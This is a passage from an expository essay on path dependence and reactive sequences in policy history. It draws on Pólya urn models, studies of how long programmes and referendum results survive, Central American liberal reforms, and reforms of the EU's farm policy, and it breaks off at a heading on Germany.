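Here P* is the amount of a policy that the public wants, P is the amount it gets, and R is its demand for more. Suppose voters want the government to spend $100 a head on defence and it spends $80. They will tell a pollster that it should spend more. If spending rises to $110, the same voters will say it should spend less, even though the amount they want has not changed.

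Wlezien tested this with the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans since 1973 whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various programmes. He compared changes in the answers with changes in the money Congress approved. When defence spending rose, demand for more of it fell, and when spending fell, demand rose. He found a similar pattern for a group of social programmes taken together. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), he and Stuart Soroka extended the work to Britain and Canada. The public responded more clearly on issues it followed closely, and less clearly where several levels of government shared responsibility.

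Later studies suggest that the thermostat model doesn't apply to every issue. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (Atkinson et al., 2021) finds that American opinion tends to move against the party in power on issues where the parties regularly disagree, but has moved in one direction for decades on some cultural questions, such as equality for women and for gay people.

Researchers also dispute whether the thermostat applies to democracy itself. Christopher Claassen, using estimates for 135 countries over up to 30 years, reported in 2020 that public support for democracy fell when a country became more democratic and rose when it became less so. When Yuehong Tai, Yue Hu and Frederick Solt repeated the analysis with more survey data and allowed for the uncertainty in measuring support, the effect disappeared.

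Evidence of a mass backlash against a single decision can be just as hard to find. Benjamin Bishin and colleagues studied American attitudes to gay people using online experiments and surveys taken around real events, and in a 2016 article they reported no backlash in public opinion, even among the groups that seemed most likely to have one. In a later book, they argue that organized opponents, more than the general public, drove the campaigns against gay rights. If they are right, a forecaster who watches only opinion polls could miss a countermove by people who opposed the change from the start.

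The thermostat model also takes the level of policy the public wants (P*) as given, but an established programme such as Medicare can raise that level. When P* rises along with actual policy (P), there may be no pressure to reverse the change.

### One problem, many solutions

The sociologist Jeffrey Haydu shares Thelen's doubts about models of path dependence, and adds that these models explain reversals badly, especially when a place follows one path for a generation and then takes the opposite one.

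From the 1880s to the 1900s, San Francisco's employers were divided, and most recognized and bargained with unions. In the 1910s they began to unite, and by the early 1920s they had driven the unions out of strongholds such as metalworking and construction.

Haydu suggests following a recurring problem and people's successive solutions to it. Employers, for example, generally want their workers to work hard without too much conflict, and they have tried both bargaining with unions and breaking them. Each solution also leaves behind something that the next can use. The civic associations that eventually united San Francisco's businessmen dated from the years when the businessmen were still divided.

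John Walton's history of California's Owens Valley, which Haydu discusses, shows the same process among people with much less power. Residents fought for decades against the loss of their water to Los Angeles. When environmentalists took up the cause in the 1970s, they reused old slogans and an even older form of organization, the citizens' committee. People who lose a fight may therefore leave later opponents better equipped.

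This approach is useful for forecasting because, if the underlying problem remains after a reaction, somebody will probably try another solution. Its weakness is that the scholar chooses the problem. San Francisco's workers would not have said their problem was how to get more work out of workers, and a problem as vague as "keeping order" could connect almost any two events.

### Do reactions explain most policy change?

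In *Process Sequencing Policy Dynamics* (2009), the political scientist Michael Howlett compares two explanations of long-term policy change. One combines random junctures with self-reinforcing sequences, and the other combines "embedded" junctures, which grow out of earlier events, with reactive sequences. He argues that the second probably accounts for the large majority of cases.

He seems right that few junctures in policy are random. The beef dispute and the California tax revolt both grew out of earlier decisions. His claim about the majority is harder to assess, because it depends on what a scholar counts. A scholar who collects policy changes will find many reactions, since unchallenged policies tend not to produce much news, while one who picks a set of policies and follows them for fifty years will find more cases like employer health insurance.

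How much policy change reactive sequences explain also depends on the definition. De Ville uses "reactive sequencing" for feedback in either direction, so the term also covers a policy that strengthens its own supporters. With a definition this broad, reactive sequences will explain most policy change almost automatically, and the finding won't help us judge whether a particular policy is likely to last.

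### Where does the chain begin?

A reactive sequence has no natural starting point. A historian of English industry could begin with the coal seams, the shortage of wood or the wind that carried William of Orange's fleet to England in 1688, and each of those has earlier causes. Mahoney proposes beginning with a contingent event, but that would exclude the coal seams, which are not an event.

García-Montoya and Mahoney offer better tests. To judge whether an event was necessary, they ask how much of history would have to change to get the same outcome without it. If it would take a large "miracle", the event was close to necessary. They also ask whether the event would still have led to the outcome under somewhat different circumstances. An important cause has to score well above 50% on at least one of these tests, and clearly above zero on both. If Collins is right about industrialization,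 the Channel wind does badly on the first, because a later rebellion or another country could have led to the same outcome.

This objection is less of a problem for forecasters, because their chain starts with the change they are asking about. They can still overestimate how much that change contributes to later events.

A related objection is that a skilled writer can make any history sound like a chain. Collins cites a classification of 500 books about historical turning points, in which 32% concern battles and wars, 25% concern close elections or legislative decisions, and 15% concern the early death or survival of a famous individual. He finds no prominent book about the moment when bureaucracy replaced older forms of rule. Battles may get more attention because they matter more, but they also make better stories than the rise of bureaucracy does.

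One safeguard is to justify each link separately. Griffin and Korstad, in *Historical Inference and Event-Structure Analysis*, describe a method that requires historians to do this and then diagram the result. A weak link is much easier to spot in a diagram than in a well-written paragraph, though the method can't supply missing evidence and two historians may draw different diagrams.

### How tight are the links?

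Mahoney requires the chain to be relatively deterministic once it has begun, and critics have attacked this from opposite sides. *Path dependency and contingency* argues that every stage of a historical sequence is open to chance. Collins believes that broad conditions determine history quite strongly and that individual links matter little. He estimates that a single battle or decision can divert the long-term pattern for perhaps 30 to 50 years. The figure comes from his study of changes in state borders, so it may not apply to laws or programmes. Thirty to 50 years is also most of an adult life, so an effect that Collins counts as temporary may last for the rest of some people's lives.

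California suggests that both sides are partly right. Voters there had rejected limits on property tax in 1968 and again in 1972. With house prices and tax bills rising, some kind of revolt was very likely by the end of the decade, whoever led it. A careful observer in 1975 could have predicted a reaction, but probably not that it would take the form of Proposition 13, because a measure that shifted the burden away from poorer homeowners might have passed first.

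## What each kind predicts about how long a change lasts

In 1966 California's legislature ordered local assessors to value all property at the same fraction of its market price, a reform that led to the tax revolt. Twelve years later, Proposition 13 replaced this system with one in which a home's taxable value depends mostly on what the owner paid. The new system is still in force after almost fifty years. So the decision to adopt the 1966 system had a lasting effect even though the system itself didn't last. This can happen in a reactive sequence because people who get rid of an arrangement often don't fully restore what came before it.

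Durability is easier to measure than lasting effect, because we can look up when a law began and ended. Lasting effect depends on what would have happened otherwise, which we can only estimate. A law can also be durable even if the vote that created it had little lasting effect. In 1984, New York became the first American state to require seat belt use, and the law is still in force. But every other state except New Hampshire has since passed one, so New York would probably have a seat belt law today even if the 1984 bill had failed.

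Scott Page, who studies complex systems and political science at the University of Michigan, gives an example of an arrangement that affected people after it ended. He suggests that laws barring women from voting influenced how women saw themselves in relation to men, and that this influenced what they did once they had the vote.

### Two urns

Page (2006) compares kinds of history using urns of coloured balls. Each urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. He suggests thinking of the balls as institutions that a society adds over time, with maroon for market-based institutions and brown for bureaucratic ones.

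The *Pólya urn* is a simple model of a self-reinforcing sequence. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn, puts it back, and adds another ball of the same colour. In the *Balancing Process*, they add a ball of the opposite colour instead, which models negative feedback, much like the thermostat model of public opinion.

After 100 draws, each urn holds 102 balls. In the Pólya urn, every number of maroon draws from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Maroon needs 62 balls to make up at least 60% of the urn, which takes 61 or more maroon draws. That covers 40 of the 101 possibilities, and another 40 give brown at least 60%. One colour therefore ends with at least 60% in 80 cases out of 101, or about 79% of the time.

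The balancing urn nearly always ends close to 51 balls of each colour, with a standard deviation of about 2.9 balls. One colour reaches 60% in about 0.03% of runs, since that takes at least 62 balls, 11 more than an even split.

The first draw also matters far more in the Pólya urn than in the balancing urn. If it is maroon, the Pólya urn holds two maroon balls and one brown, so the next ball added has a two-thirds chance of being maroon. Later draws don't change the proportion on average, so the first draw raises maroon's expected final share from 50% to about 67%. In the balancing urn, a maroon draw adds a brown ball, which makes a brown draw more likely, and a brown draw adds a maroon ball. By the end, the first draw has shifted the expected share by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

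The same calculation works for any draw. These figures show how many percentage points one draw moves the expected final share if the urn is about even beforehand.

| Draw | Pólya urn | Balancing urn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 16.7 | 0.01 |
| 10th | 4.2 | 0.05 |
| 50th | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 100th | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the Pólya urn, the first draw matters about 34 times as much as the last, while in the balancing urn, the last draw matters about 50 times as much as the first.

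Some close elections seem to resemble an early draw from the Pólya urn. LSE Blogs' *Elections have big consequences that last for decades* describes American districts where voters are almost evenly split between a Democrat and a Republican. Voters tend to keep re-electing whoever wins, and the winner votes the same way in the legislature throughout a long career. The researchers found no evidence that senior legislators had moved toward their district's views. A handful of voters can therefore affect legislation for decades, though their effect is presumably much smaller once the legislator retires.

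### Does the past matter in the long run?

Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, points out that history can matter at every moment and still "not matter in the long run." He calls a process *outcome dependent* if what happens in one period depends on what happened earlier, or on the date. He calls it *equilibrium dependent* if the long-run pattern of outcomes depends on what happened earlier. The Pólya urn is both, because one run may settle at 80% maroon and another at 37%. The balancing urn is only outcome dependent, because each draw changes the odds for the next one but every run heads toward an even split.

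His example is the settlement of the American West. Where people moved in 1852 depended on where others had moved in the three years before. But he thinks people would eventually have gone from Ohio to California even if nobody had found gold there. This seems plausible, but for the people who already lived in California, it mattered enormously when the settlers arrived and how many came at once.

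The Ergodic Theorem makes it harder than one might expect to establish that an effect is permanent. If a process has a finite number of possible states, fixed rules for moving between them, and some route from any state to any other, however improbable, then it has only one long-run pattern, whatever happened first.

In one of Page's models, an early advantage disappears quickly under these conditions. Two parties compete for power, and whichever party holds it has a two-thirds chance of keeping it in each round. After five rounds, the party that started in power has a 50.2% chance of being in power. The American rule on family-planning money has a similar history. Knowing that a Republican was president in 1984 barely helps predict whether the rule will be in force in 2050. But Reagan's decision did create the rule that later presidents have been switching on and off.

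Anyone who claims that an event had a permanent effect should therefore be able to say which of the theorem's conditions fails. Often the event has changed the rules, as when the opponents of the fishing agency took away the government's power to license any trade. It might instead have made some outcome unreachable, but this is hard to prove because there may be a route nobody has thought of. There may also be so many possible states that a difference takes, say, 200 years to fade, which makes it permanent for most practical purposes.

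### When opponents build the same system

Page's *Balancing Pólya Process* is a counterexample to the idea that self-reinforcing sequences leave permanent effects and negative feedback erases them.

The urn starts with one maroon, one red, one brown and one green ball. Drawing maroon adds a red ball, and drawing red adds a maroon one. Brown and green work the same way. Each draw makes the same color less likely on the next draw. If the first ball is maroon, the chance of drawing maroon again falls from one in four to one in five.

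If we now paint the red ball maroon and the green ball brown, the urn starts with two balls of each colour. Each draw adds a ball of the colour drawn, so this is a Pólya urn. The first draw raises the expected final share of its pair from 50% to 60%, and on average that advantage never goes away.

Two parties might fight over a state pension, with one raising it whenever it wins and the other cutting it. Each move helps the opposing party at the next election. But both parties' reforms give the pension office more staff and records, and workers plan their retirement around the state scheme, so fewer of them buy private pensions. A journalist covering the elections would see a reactive sequence, while a historian comparing the country with one that never had a state pension would see a self-reinforcing one. Both would be right, so forecasters need to specify whether they are predicting the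 pension's size or its existence.

Page proves that increasing returns are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for equilibrium dependence. He uses the Balancing Pólya Process to show that they aren't necessary. No colour in that urn has increasing returns, yet early draws still have a permanent effect.

He shows that increasing returns aren't sufficient with an urn that starts with one maroon ball and two brown. Drawing maroon adds one ball of each colour, so a maroon first draw raises the chance of maroon from 33% to 40%. Drawing brown adds only brown balls, and more of them the later the draw comes. Both colours have increasing returns, but brown's are so much stronger that its share approaches 100% whichever colours are drawn first.

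Page thinks the early car industry was like this. Electric cars outsold petrol cars at first, and both became cheaper to make as sales grew. But a driver could carry petrol in a can, most Americans lived in the countryside, and the limited electricity supply served the cities. He suggests that petrol would win almost every time if we could rerun history a million times. Nobody can check this, and a better battery in 1900 might have changed the result. Even so, a forecaster who sees increasing returns, such as a new programme gaining supporters every year, has good evidence that the programme will last. This isn't evidence that the founding vote had a lasting effect, because the same programme might have won anyway.

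### What an early choice rules out

Page argues that scholars looking for path dependence pay too much attention to what an early choice encourages and too little to what it prevents. He supports this with a model of a government that considers projects one at a time. The government can't undo a project it has approved, but it can reconsider one it has rejected. Some projects affect the value of others, which economists call *externalities*.

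Suppose each of three projects would lose 5 on its own, but each pair produces an extra benefit of 6. The government rejects the first project. When the second comes up, the government rejects both, since together they would still lose 4. With the third, the losses add up to 15 and the three pairs bring in 18, so the government approves all of them. It would have approved the same three projects whatever order they came up in.

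Page proves that this holds more generally. If all the externalities are positive, a government can follow a rule that always leads to the best set of projects, whatever order they arrive in. The order can have a lasting effect on such a government only if at least one project makes another less valuable. Projects can easily reduce each other's value because they compete for money, land, time and political support. Page cites Terry Karl's work on oil-rich states, where easy profits from oil remove the incentive to develop other industries. In his reinterpretation of the history of American health insurance, individual plans became a worse deal as insurers built their business around employers, and this may have mattered as much as the growing appeal of employer plans.

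The model is less helpful for judging how long an arrangement will last, because Page assumes that reversing an approved project is infinitely expensive, which rules out reversals. It is still useful for judging lasting effects. Someone assessing a new programme should ask which other programmes will not get money or staff because of it, as well as who will defend it. Even if a later government closes the new programme, those alternatives may no longer exist.

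### Six likely steps

The balancing urn represents only reactions that push a system back. In other reactive sequences, each response leads somewhere new, and the order of events matters. Order doesn't matter even in the Pólya urn, where three maroon draws and one brown leave the same balls whichever came first. (Page calls this "phat dependence", since "phat" is an anagram of "path" and the past matters but its order doesn't.)

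Suppose an outcome depends on a chain of six different events, each with a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all six happen is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. With ten events, it is about 35%. A forecaster at the beginning should therefore give the six-event outcome little better than even odds, even though a historian who knows the result can describe six steps that each seem almost inevitable.

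A self-reinforcing sequence does better because each step makes the next one more likely. Suppose the first step also has a 90% chance of success, but the risk of failure halves with each later step. The sequence then has about an 82% chance of getting through six steps, and this falls only to about 81% however many more steps are added.

The 53% figure applies to one particular chain of events. If other chains could lead to the same outcome, as Collins argued about industrialization, the outcome is more likely than this chain. A chain that breaks still leaves some things changed. If California's voters had rejected Proposition 13, they would still have had high tax bills and two experienced protest movements.

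### The predictions

These models lead to different predictions about what a change will do and when people can affect it.

| | Self-reinforcing sequence | Negative feedback | Reactive chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is it cheapest to intervene? | At the beginning | Just before the date that matters | Before a link that could go either way |
| Whom does time help? | Defenders of the change | Whoever is behind | Opponents, until they win |
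| How predictable is the end state? | Poorly at first, much better later | Fairly well from the start | Poorly, improving with each link |
| What is most likely to last? | The arrangement itself | The overall balance | Effects on other arrangements |

The urns give a rough idea of how much the timing of an intervention matters. Adding one extra maroon ball to a Pólya urn at the start raises maroon's expected final share from 50% to 67%. Halfway through, if the urn holds 26 balls of each colour, the same increase takes 26 extra maroon balls.

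The period when a change is easy to reverse can also end suddenly. In another of Page's urns, the contents stay the same until three draws in a row are the same colour, and then someone removes the other colour for good. This happens after only seven draws on average.

Balls added early to the balancing urn are mostly wasted, because later draws cancel their effect. Anyone who wants maroon to be ahead on a particular day should add balls just before it, and anyone who wants it to stay ahead has to keep adding them. In a reactive chain, the effort required depends more on the goal, because preventing a particular outcome requires breaking only one of the six links, while bringing it about requires all six to hold.

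A self-reinforcing change becomes easier to defend over time because people keep investing in it and adjusting to it. In a reactive sequence, opponents can use the time to organize and win elections. But once they win, they have to defend their own arrangement, and the people they defeated may start organizing too. Waiting can also hurt opponents if people come to rely on the change, as might have happened with the 1988 Medicare expansion.

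The best initial forecast for either urn is that each colour will end up with half the balls. In the Pólya urn, the standard deviation of that forecast is 29 percentage points at the start, but falls to about 5 points if the urn is still even after 50 draws, with 50 left. In the balancing urn, it is 2.9 points at the start and 2.7 points halfway through. Seeing the first part of a sequence therefore greatly improves a forecast of where it will end if the sequence is self-reinforcing, but hardly improves it if the sequence has negative feedback.

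The ages at which laws and programmes end offer a test of these predictions. If most are self-reinforcing, the risk of ending should fall as they get older. If most provoke reactions, the risk should rise as opponents organize, or jump when they take power.

### How long programmes and laws survive

Eric Patashnik, who wrote *Countermobilization*, told the Niskanen Center that people often think government programmes are immortal because they look at the ones that survived, such as Social Security, and forget the ones that didn't.

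In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell avoided this problem by following American federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003, including those that ended. According to Patashnik's summary, a programme is most vulnerable in its first decade, when it has a 4% to 5% chance each year of ending or changing into something else. At that rate, between 60% and 66% of programmes would still be intact after ten years.

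A risk that is highest early on fits the prediction for self-reinforcing sequences. But Berry and his colleagues also found that a programme was at greater risk when the partisan makeup of Congress differed more from that of the Congress that created it. That looks more like a reaction, with opponents waiting for a majority. Both processes may well affect the same programme.

Programmes may also end more often in their early years because the fragile ones tend to end first. Suppose that half of all new programmes are fragile, with a 10% chance of ending each year, and half are sturdy, with a 1% chance, and that these chances never change. In the first year, 5.5% of the programmes end. After 20 years, most of the survivors are sturdy, and only about 2.2% end in the next year. The rate has fallen by more than half, though no programme has become harder to end. Unless researchers can measure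 how fragile each programme was at the start, they can't tell entrenchment from the early loss of fragile programmes.

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied how long major American laws kept their original terms. Congress was more likely to amend a law if control of the government had been divided when it passed, or if the House and Senate had disagreed more. Laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws made by strong, unified ones. This is a little surprising, since politicians often praise bipartisan laws for lasting. A unified coalition may be better able to write a law that suits it and to protect that law afterwards.

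But Maltzman and Shipan count a law as changed whether Congress strengthened or weakened it. They therefore record the same outcome, a law that didn't last in its original form, when a programme's clients successfully lobby for more money (self-reinforcement) and when its opponents cut it in half (a reaction). To use amendments as a test, a researcher would have to record the direction of each one, and many amendments strengthen one part of a law while weakening another.

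How long a change appears to last also depends on whether a researcher tracks the whole law or its individual provisions. The Affordable Care Act is still in force, but Scheffler (2024) points out that Congress and the courts have repealed or cut back several of its most important provisions, some before they took effect. One was a tax on expensive employer health plans, which Congress postponed twice and then repealed in 2019. Scheffler traces the losses partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which what helps a law pass also makes it less secure later.

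### What happens after a close vote

None of these studies can show whether a law would have come into force anyway. Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) comes much closer in *How long do policy changes matter*. He collected more than 800 policies that American states had put to a referendum since 1900, all decided by no more than 2.5 percentage points. Luck probably had a lot to do with results that close, so the policies that narrowly failed are a reasonable guide to what would have happened if those that narrowly passed had failed too.

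A hundred years later, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force. So were just under 40% of those that narrowly failed, because they were adopted later. The 80% measures durability, while the gap of about 40 points measures the vote's lasting effect. Roughly half of the winning policies that were in force would have been in force even if they had lost the vote.

Only the earliest referendums are at least 100 years old, so the hundred-year figures may not apply to more recent ones. But the effect was similar after 20 and 40 years, and Freitas-Groff found much the same pattern in smaller samples of legislation and of referendums in other countries.

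The results also show that people respond to losing. Many of the failed policies passed within a few years or decades, after which the passage rate levelled off. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) found a similar response in local votes on land conservation. Places where a referendum narrowly failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums than places where one narrowly passed.

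*Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) explains that when researchers compare places years after a close vote, they also pick up the effects of later votes. The 40-point figure therefore measures the effect when supporters of a failed policy are free to try again. Freitas-Groff estimates that the effect would be about 60 points if nobody tried again. His estimate assumes that winning on a fifth attempt has the same effect as winning on the first, which he admits is a fairly strong assumption.

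His explanation for the persistence fits neither kind of sequence well. He finds no evidence that policies create their own support or that voters change their minds once a policy is in place, and only slight signs of backlash or of one step leading to another. His data fit better with the idea that people pay attention to an issue around the time of the vote and then move on.

On this account, the law lasts because most people have stopped thinking about it, and a change in the news could make them start again. One could call this self-reinforcement, since the policy does become safer as people forget about it, but nobody is building up a defence of the law. Attention also fades after a policy fails, which would explain why so many failed policies stay failed.

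This suggests that the best forecast for many policies is little change. In Freitas-Groff's data, however, policies were less persistent if they directly affected more people or received more news coverage beforehand.

Freitas-Groff also looked for reactions only in the later history of the same policy. If voters adopted a licensing law, then repealed it and banned all licensing, his method would record the repeal but not the ban. It could easily miss California's tax revolt for the same reason. His figures are therefore good evidence about how long policies stay in force, but much weaker evidence about how far their effects spread.

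Other researchers have studied effects that outlast an arrangement by centuries. Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found that members of African ethnic groups that suffered more from the slave trade are less trusting today. To separate the effect of the trade from other causes, they used each group's distance from the coast. *LATE for History* (2021) points out that this method measures the effect only in groups whose distance from the coast determined whether they were raided. These may have been the groups that benefited most from trust and so had the most reason to preserve it. If so, the estimate would exaggerate how long such effects last elsewhere. The same reasoning suggests that a study of civic life in different cities would underestimate persistence, because its estimate comes from the places where persistence was lowest.

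## How to tell the two kinds apart in real histories

Survival statistics show how many laws last, but not what kept a particular law in place or who got rid of it. To learn that, we have to follow the histories of individual laws. The definitions of the two kinds of sequence suggest four questions to ask at each step.

| Question | Self-reinforcing sequence | Reactive sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes the next step? | Mostly people who gained from the last one | Mostly people who lost from it or feel threatened by it |
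| Does it go in the same direction? | Yes | Often not |
| Does the cost of reversal rise? | Yes, as people adjust and invest | Not necessarily, and it may fall as opponents organize |
| Would removing a middle event change the outcome? | Usually not by much | Often by a lot |

It is usually easiest to find out who took the next step, since there are records of who proposed a law or led a revolt. But one group can be on both sides, as when farmers gain from a subsidy but resent the inspections that come with it.

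Whether a step goes in the same direction depends on what we measure. For example, two parties can fight over the size of a state pension while the pension itself becomes more secure.

The best evidence of how hard a political change is to reverse comes from past attempts to reverse it. If each attempt takes more votes, money or force than the last, reversal is getting harder. If nobody has tried, reversal may be hopeless, or people may not care enough to attempt it.

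To judge whether a middle event mattered, we have to imagine history without it, so the answer is always partly a guess. In a self-reinforcing process such as a Pólya urn, one draw from the middle barely matters, whereas removing one event from a reactive sequence can prevent the outcome. But if the outcome would have happened anyway, the sequence isn't necessarily self-reinforcing, because other causes may have been enough to produce it, as with New York's seat belt law.

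The answers often conflict. This may mean that a history contains both kinds of sequence, so it helps to ask the questions separately for each period.

### Coffee and armies in Central America

In the 1960s, Costa Rica was a democracy without an army. The armies of Guatemala and El Salvador ruled their countries with a great deal of violence. Governments in Honduras and Nicaragua relied more on patronage and bribes. Yet all five had been neighbouring provinces of the Spanish empire, and all depended on crop exports.

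James Mahoney's *The legacies of liberalism* (2001) is about how the five Central American countries ended up so different. In a shorter version, published in Spanish as *Liberalismo radical, reformista y frustrado* (2011), he starts with a series of nineteenth-century presidents, most of them dictators, who called themselves liberals. They wanted to weaken the Church, turn communal land into private farms and sell coffee abroad, but they differed over how to do it. Mahoney gives their farm policies a score from 1 to 3 on each of three measures: how much communal land they privatized, how far they favoured large estates and how much force they used. Guatemala and Nicaragua score 8 out of 9, El Salvador 7, and Costa Rica and Honduras 4.

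Guatemala's liberals took power in 1871 under a moderate, Miguel García Granados. While he worked on a constitution and quarrelled with the elite, his commander in the west, Justo Rufino Barrios, built an army. Uprisings and a war with Honduras made the president depend on that army, and by 1873 Barrios had replaced him. Barrios founded a military academy and revived a colonial system of forced labour to supply the plantations with workers. Coffee exports tripled during his rule.

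In El Salvador, Rafael Zaldívar created a standing army of 1,427 men in 1876 and later abolished communal landholding altogether. Mahoney argues that both presidents built armies mainly to stay in office, and that these armies made the coffee boom possible. The boom then gave the state more reason to keep soldiers, because planters faced a growing number of poor and angry peasants. After 1912 El Salvador had a National Guard, with nearly all of its men in the western coffee districts.

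Costa Rica's liberals had few conservative enemies, and the country had few labourers for plantations. The government gave land away or sold it cheaply, with preference for people who already farmed it. In the 1840s, only 11 of 89 coffee farms in the central highlands were larger than about 35 hectares. A coffee elite did emerge, but it made its money from lending, processing and exporting, and it didn't need an army to control the countryside. It used the army mainly in feuds between leading families.

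General Tomás Guardia, who ruled from 1870 to 1882, ended that by making the army a professional force that answered to him. His successors could then cut its budget without provoking a coup. The families had lost their usual way of settling disputes and turned to elections, which they often rigged.

Honduras started out much like Costa Rica, and Nicaragua much like Guatemala, but neither stayed on the same course for long. American companies took over the Honduran banana trade, and by 1930 bananas made up almost 90% of the country's exports. In Nicaragua, the United States forced President José Santos Zelaya out in 1909 and then supervised the government for about two decades. Both countries ended up with weak states and weak landowners, and a traditional strongman took over each in the 1930s.

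Most large reactions against the liberal order came after 1930. In 1932 Salvadoran peasants rose against the landowners. The army killed some 30,000 people by Mahoney's figure (other estimates vary widely) and began to govern directly. In Guatemala, civilians and progressive officers brought in elections in 1944, and President Jacobo Arbenz later began to redistribute land. A CIA-backed coup removed him in 1954.

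In Costa Rica, President Rafael Calderón allied with the communists in the early 1940s and passed welfare laws. Part of the elite opposed him, and a disputed election in 1948 led to a short civil war. The winners abolished the army the next year, and most factions came to accept that open elections were safer than more fighting.

Honduras had less of a reaction. *Los orígenes del predominio militar en los sistemas políticos salvadoreño y hondureño* (Pérez Pineda, 2008) summarizes Mahoney's explanation that Hondurans had no powerful national elite to direct their demands at. Workers protested against foreign companies, and the country had no democratic opening in the 1920s and 1930s. El Salvador had one under President Pío Romero Bosque from 1927 to 1931, before the army intervened.

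From the 1870s to the 1920s, Guatemala, El Salvador and Costa Rica mostly meet the tests for self-reinforcement. Rulers and planters who had gained from one step usually took the next, in the same direction. Reversal also became harder. In 1870 a Guatemalan government could preserve communal land by doing nothing, but by the 1950s it had to defeat the landowners and the army to give land back to peasants.

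After 1930, people harmed by the reforms took more of the steps in the sequence, and Guatemala changed direction in 1944 and again in 1954. This part of the history was reactive, but the earlier, self-reinforcing part had determined what resources each side could fight with. Salvadoran landowners, unlike Costa Rican ones, could call on an army that had spent decades policing the coffee districts.

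Asking what would have happened without a middle event gives different answers in different countries. Mahoney thinks Guatemala's army would probably have overthrown Arbenz even without American help, because he was changing the rural order. But he thinks American intervention was decisive in Nicaragua. Zelaya had spent sixteen years there on policies that score the same as Guatemala's, but Nicaragua ended up resembling Honduras, where policy had been nearly the opposite. A sequence can therefore be self-reinforcing for more than a decade and still be weak enough for an outside power to stop it.

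The political scientist Deborah Yashar puts the turning point later, in the 1940s and 1950s, when different coalitions formed for and against reform in Guatemala and Costa Rica. Mahoney finds this fairly convincing for those two countries, but replies that El Salvador's reformers in the 1940s were about as moderate as Costa Rica's, and El Salvador still got military rule. He also accepts that Costa Rica's democracy could not have come about without the events of the 1940s, so his disagreement with Yashar is partly about how much each period contributed.

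Pérez Pineda has a more damaging objection, based on Aldo Lauria-Santiago's work in the Salvadoran archives. According to Lauria-Santiago, the government wanted to turn peasants into commercial farmers, and most of them did get title to their land. Problems arose later because there was little spare land for their children. Extreme rural inequality did not fully develop until the 1920s.

Mahoney cites the same research and says the reforms planted the seeds of inequality. But if the process took forty years, Salvadorans had much longer to act than the phrase "critical juncture" suggests. A limit on land sales in 1890, for example, might have been enough to change course. The history still fits a self-reinforcing sequence, but the original decision looks less important than the decades of inaction that followed.

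### Farm policy in the European Union

The Common Agricultural Policy, the European Union's system of farm support, changed far more peacefully, but its history is just as hard to classify.

From the 1960s, the European Community kept food prices high by taxing imports, buying up what farmers couldn't sell and subsidizing exports. Farmers responded by producing more. *Change and the CAP* (Reich 2016), a master's thesis on the dairy sector, describes how the Community went from being a net importer of food at the start of the 1960s to having surpluses of most products by the end of the 1970s. In 1984 ministers gave each country a milk quota, with fines for exceeding it.

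The quotas left the system of high prices in place. In 1992 Ray MacSharry, the commissioner for agriculture, persuaded ministers to cut the guaranteed price of cereals by roughly 30% and compensate farmers with direct payments. Daugbjerg (2009) argues that this set off a reactive sequence that ended in another large reform in 2003, and that each reform created opportunities for the next.

The 1992 reform created new problems. High prices had hidden the cost of farm support in shopping bills, but direct payments appeared in the budget, where anyone could see how much went to the largest farms. Past price cuts also became a weaker justification for the payments over time.

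The payments also made farm support easier for other countries to attack. The Uruguay Round agreement exempted the payments from cuts, but they still depended on how much land a farmer planted or how many animals he kept. They therefore encouraged production, and nobody could be sure that the exemption would survive the next round of talks. Ten more countries were also preparing to join the EU, some with very large numbers of farmers.

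In 1999 ministers cut prices again, compensated farmers for part of the loss and gave rural development a larger role. In 2003 Franz Fischler, by then the commissioner, got them to *decouple* most of the payments, so that farmers would receive the money whatever they produced. Farmers also had to meet environmental and animal welfare standards to get the full amount. Decoupling was possible only because MacSharry had introduced the payments earlier.

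It is hard to say whether winners or losers took these steps. *The Logic of Policy Development* (Lynggaard and Nedergaard 2009) reviews a large body of research in which farm ministers and the farm lobby usually defend the policy, while the Commission and world trade rules are the main sources of pressure for change. Consumers and taxpayers paid for the policy but were too poorly organized to do much about it. Foreign exporters also lost from it, and they pushed back through the trade talks. The Commission mainly wanted to free up money and staff for its other plans, so it wasn't a loser in the same way.

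The direction is clearer, since the main reforms from 1992 to 2003 all moved farm support away from high prices.

Reversing the reforms also seems to have become harder. Before the next big reform, in 2013, conditions had come to favour people who wanted to return to older kinds of farm support. World trade talks had stalled, for example, and the European Parliament had gained an equal say over farm law. Daugbjerg and Swinbank, in *Three Decades of Policy Layering and Politically Sustainable Reform* (2016), find that the earlier reforms survived anyway, and they attribute this to *layering*, in which reformers add new aims and instruments to a policy over many years instead of replacing it all at once.

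In *Designing Durable Policy Reforms*, Daugbjerg adds that each new layer changes which groups have a stake in the policy and whether they will fight over it. The environmental rules made decoupled payments easier to justify to the public, and even to farmers. By 2013, anyone who wanted to restore the old system would probably have faced opposition from trading partners, environmental groups and many farmers who had planned their finances around an annual payment.

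Some layers may be less secure than others, though. In 2024, after farmers across Europe blocked roads with tractors, the EU dropped a rule that required many of them to keep a small part of their arable land out of production, but the payments continued.

If ministers had failed to agree in 1999, the trade talks and the new member states would still have put pressure on them, and they might well have reached something like the 2003 reform a few years later. The 2003 reform depended more on the 1992 reform. Without it, ministers would have had to abandon high prices and decouple payments in one step, and farmers would have fought harder.

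Daugbjerg's term "reactive" therefore describes what prompted the reforms better than their overall course. Pressure from trading partners and the budget started each round, but each round made it harder to go back, so the sequence was largely self-reinforcing. The pressure was against what remained of the old policy, and few of the people pushing for change in 2003 wanted to undo MacSharry's 1992 reform.

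The milk quotas of 1984 were a reaction to overproduction, and they lasted 31 years, even as ministers reformed other parts of the policy. Governments confirmed in 2008 that the quotas would end, then raised the limits gradually, giving dairy farmers until 2015 to adjust. Reich describes this as a planned "soft landing". It suggests that much of the difficulty of reversing the quotas lay in reversing them quickly.

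### Germany from 1918 to 1949

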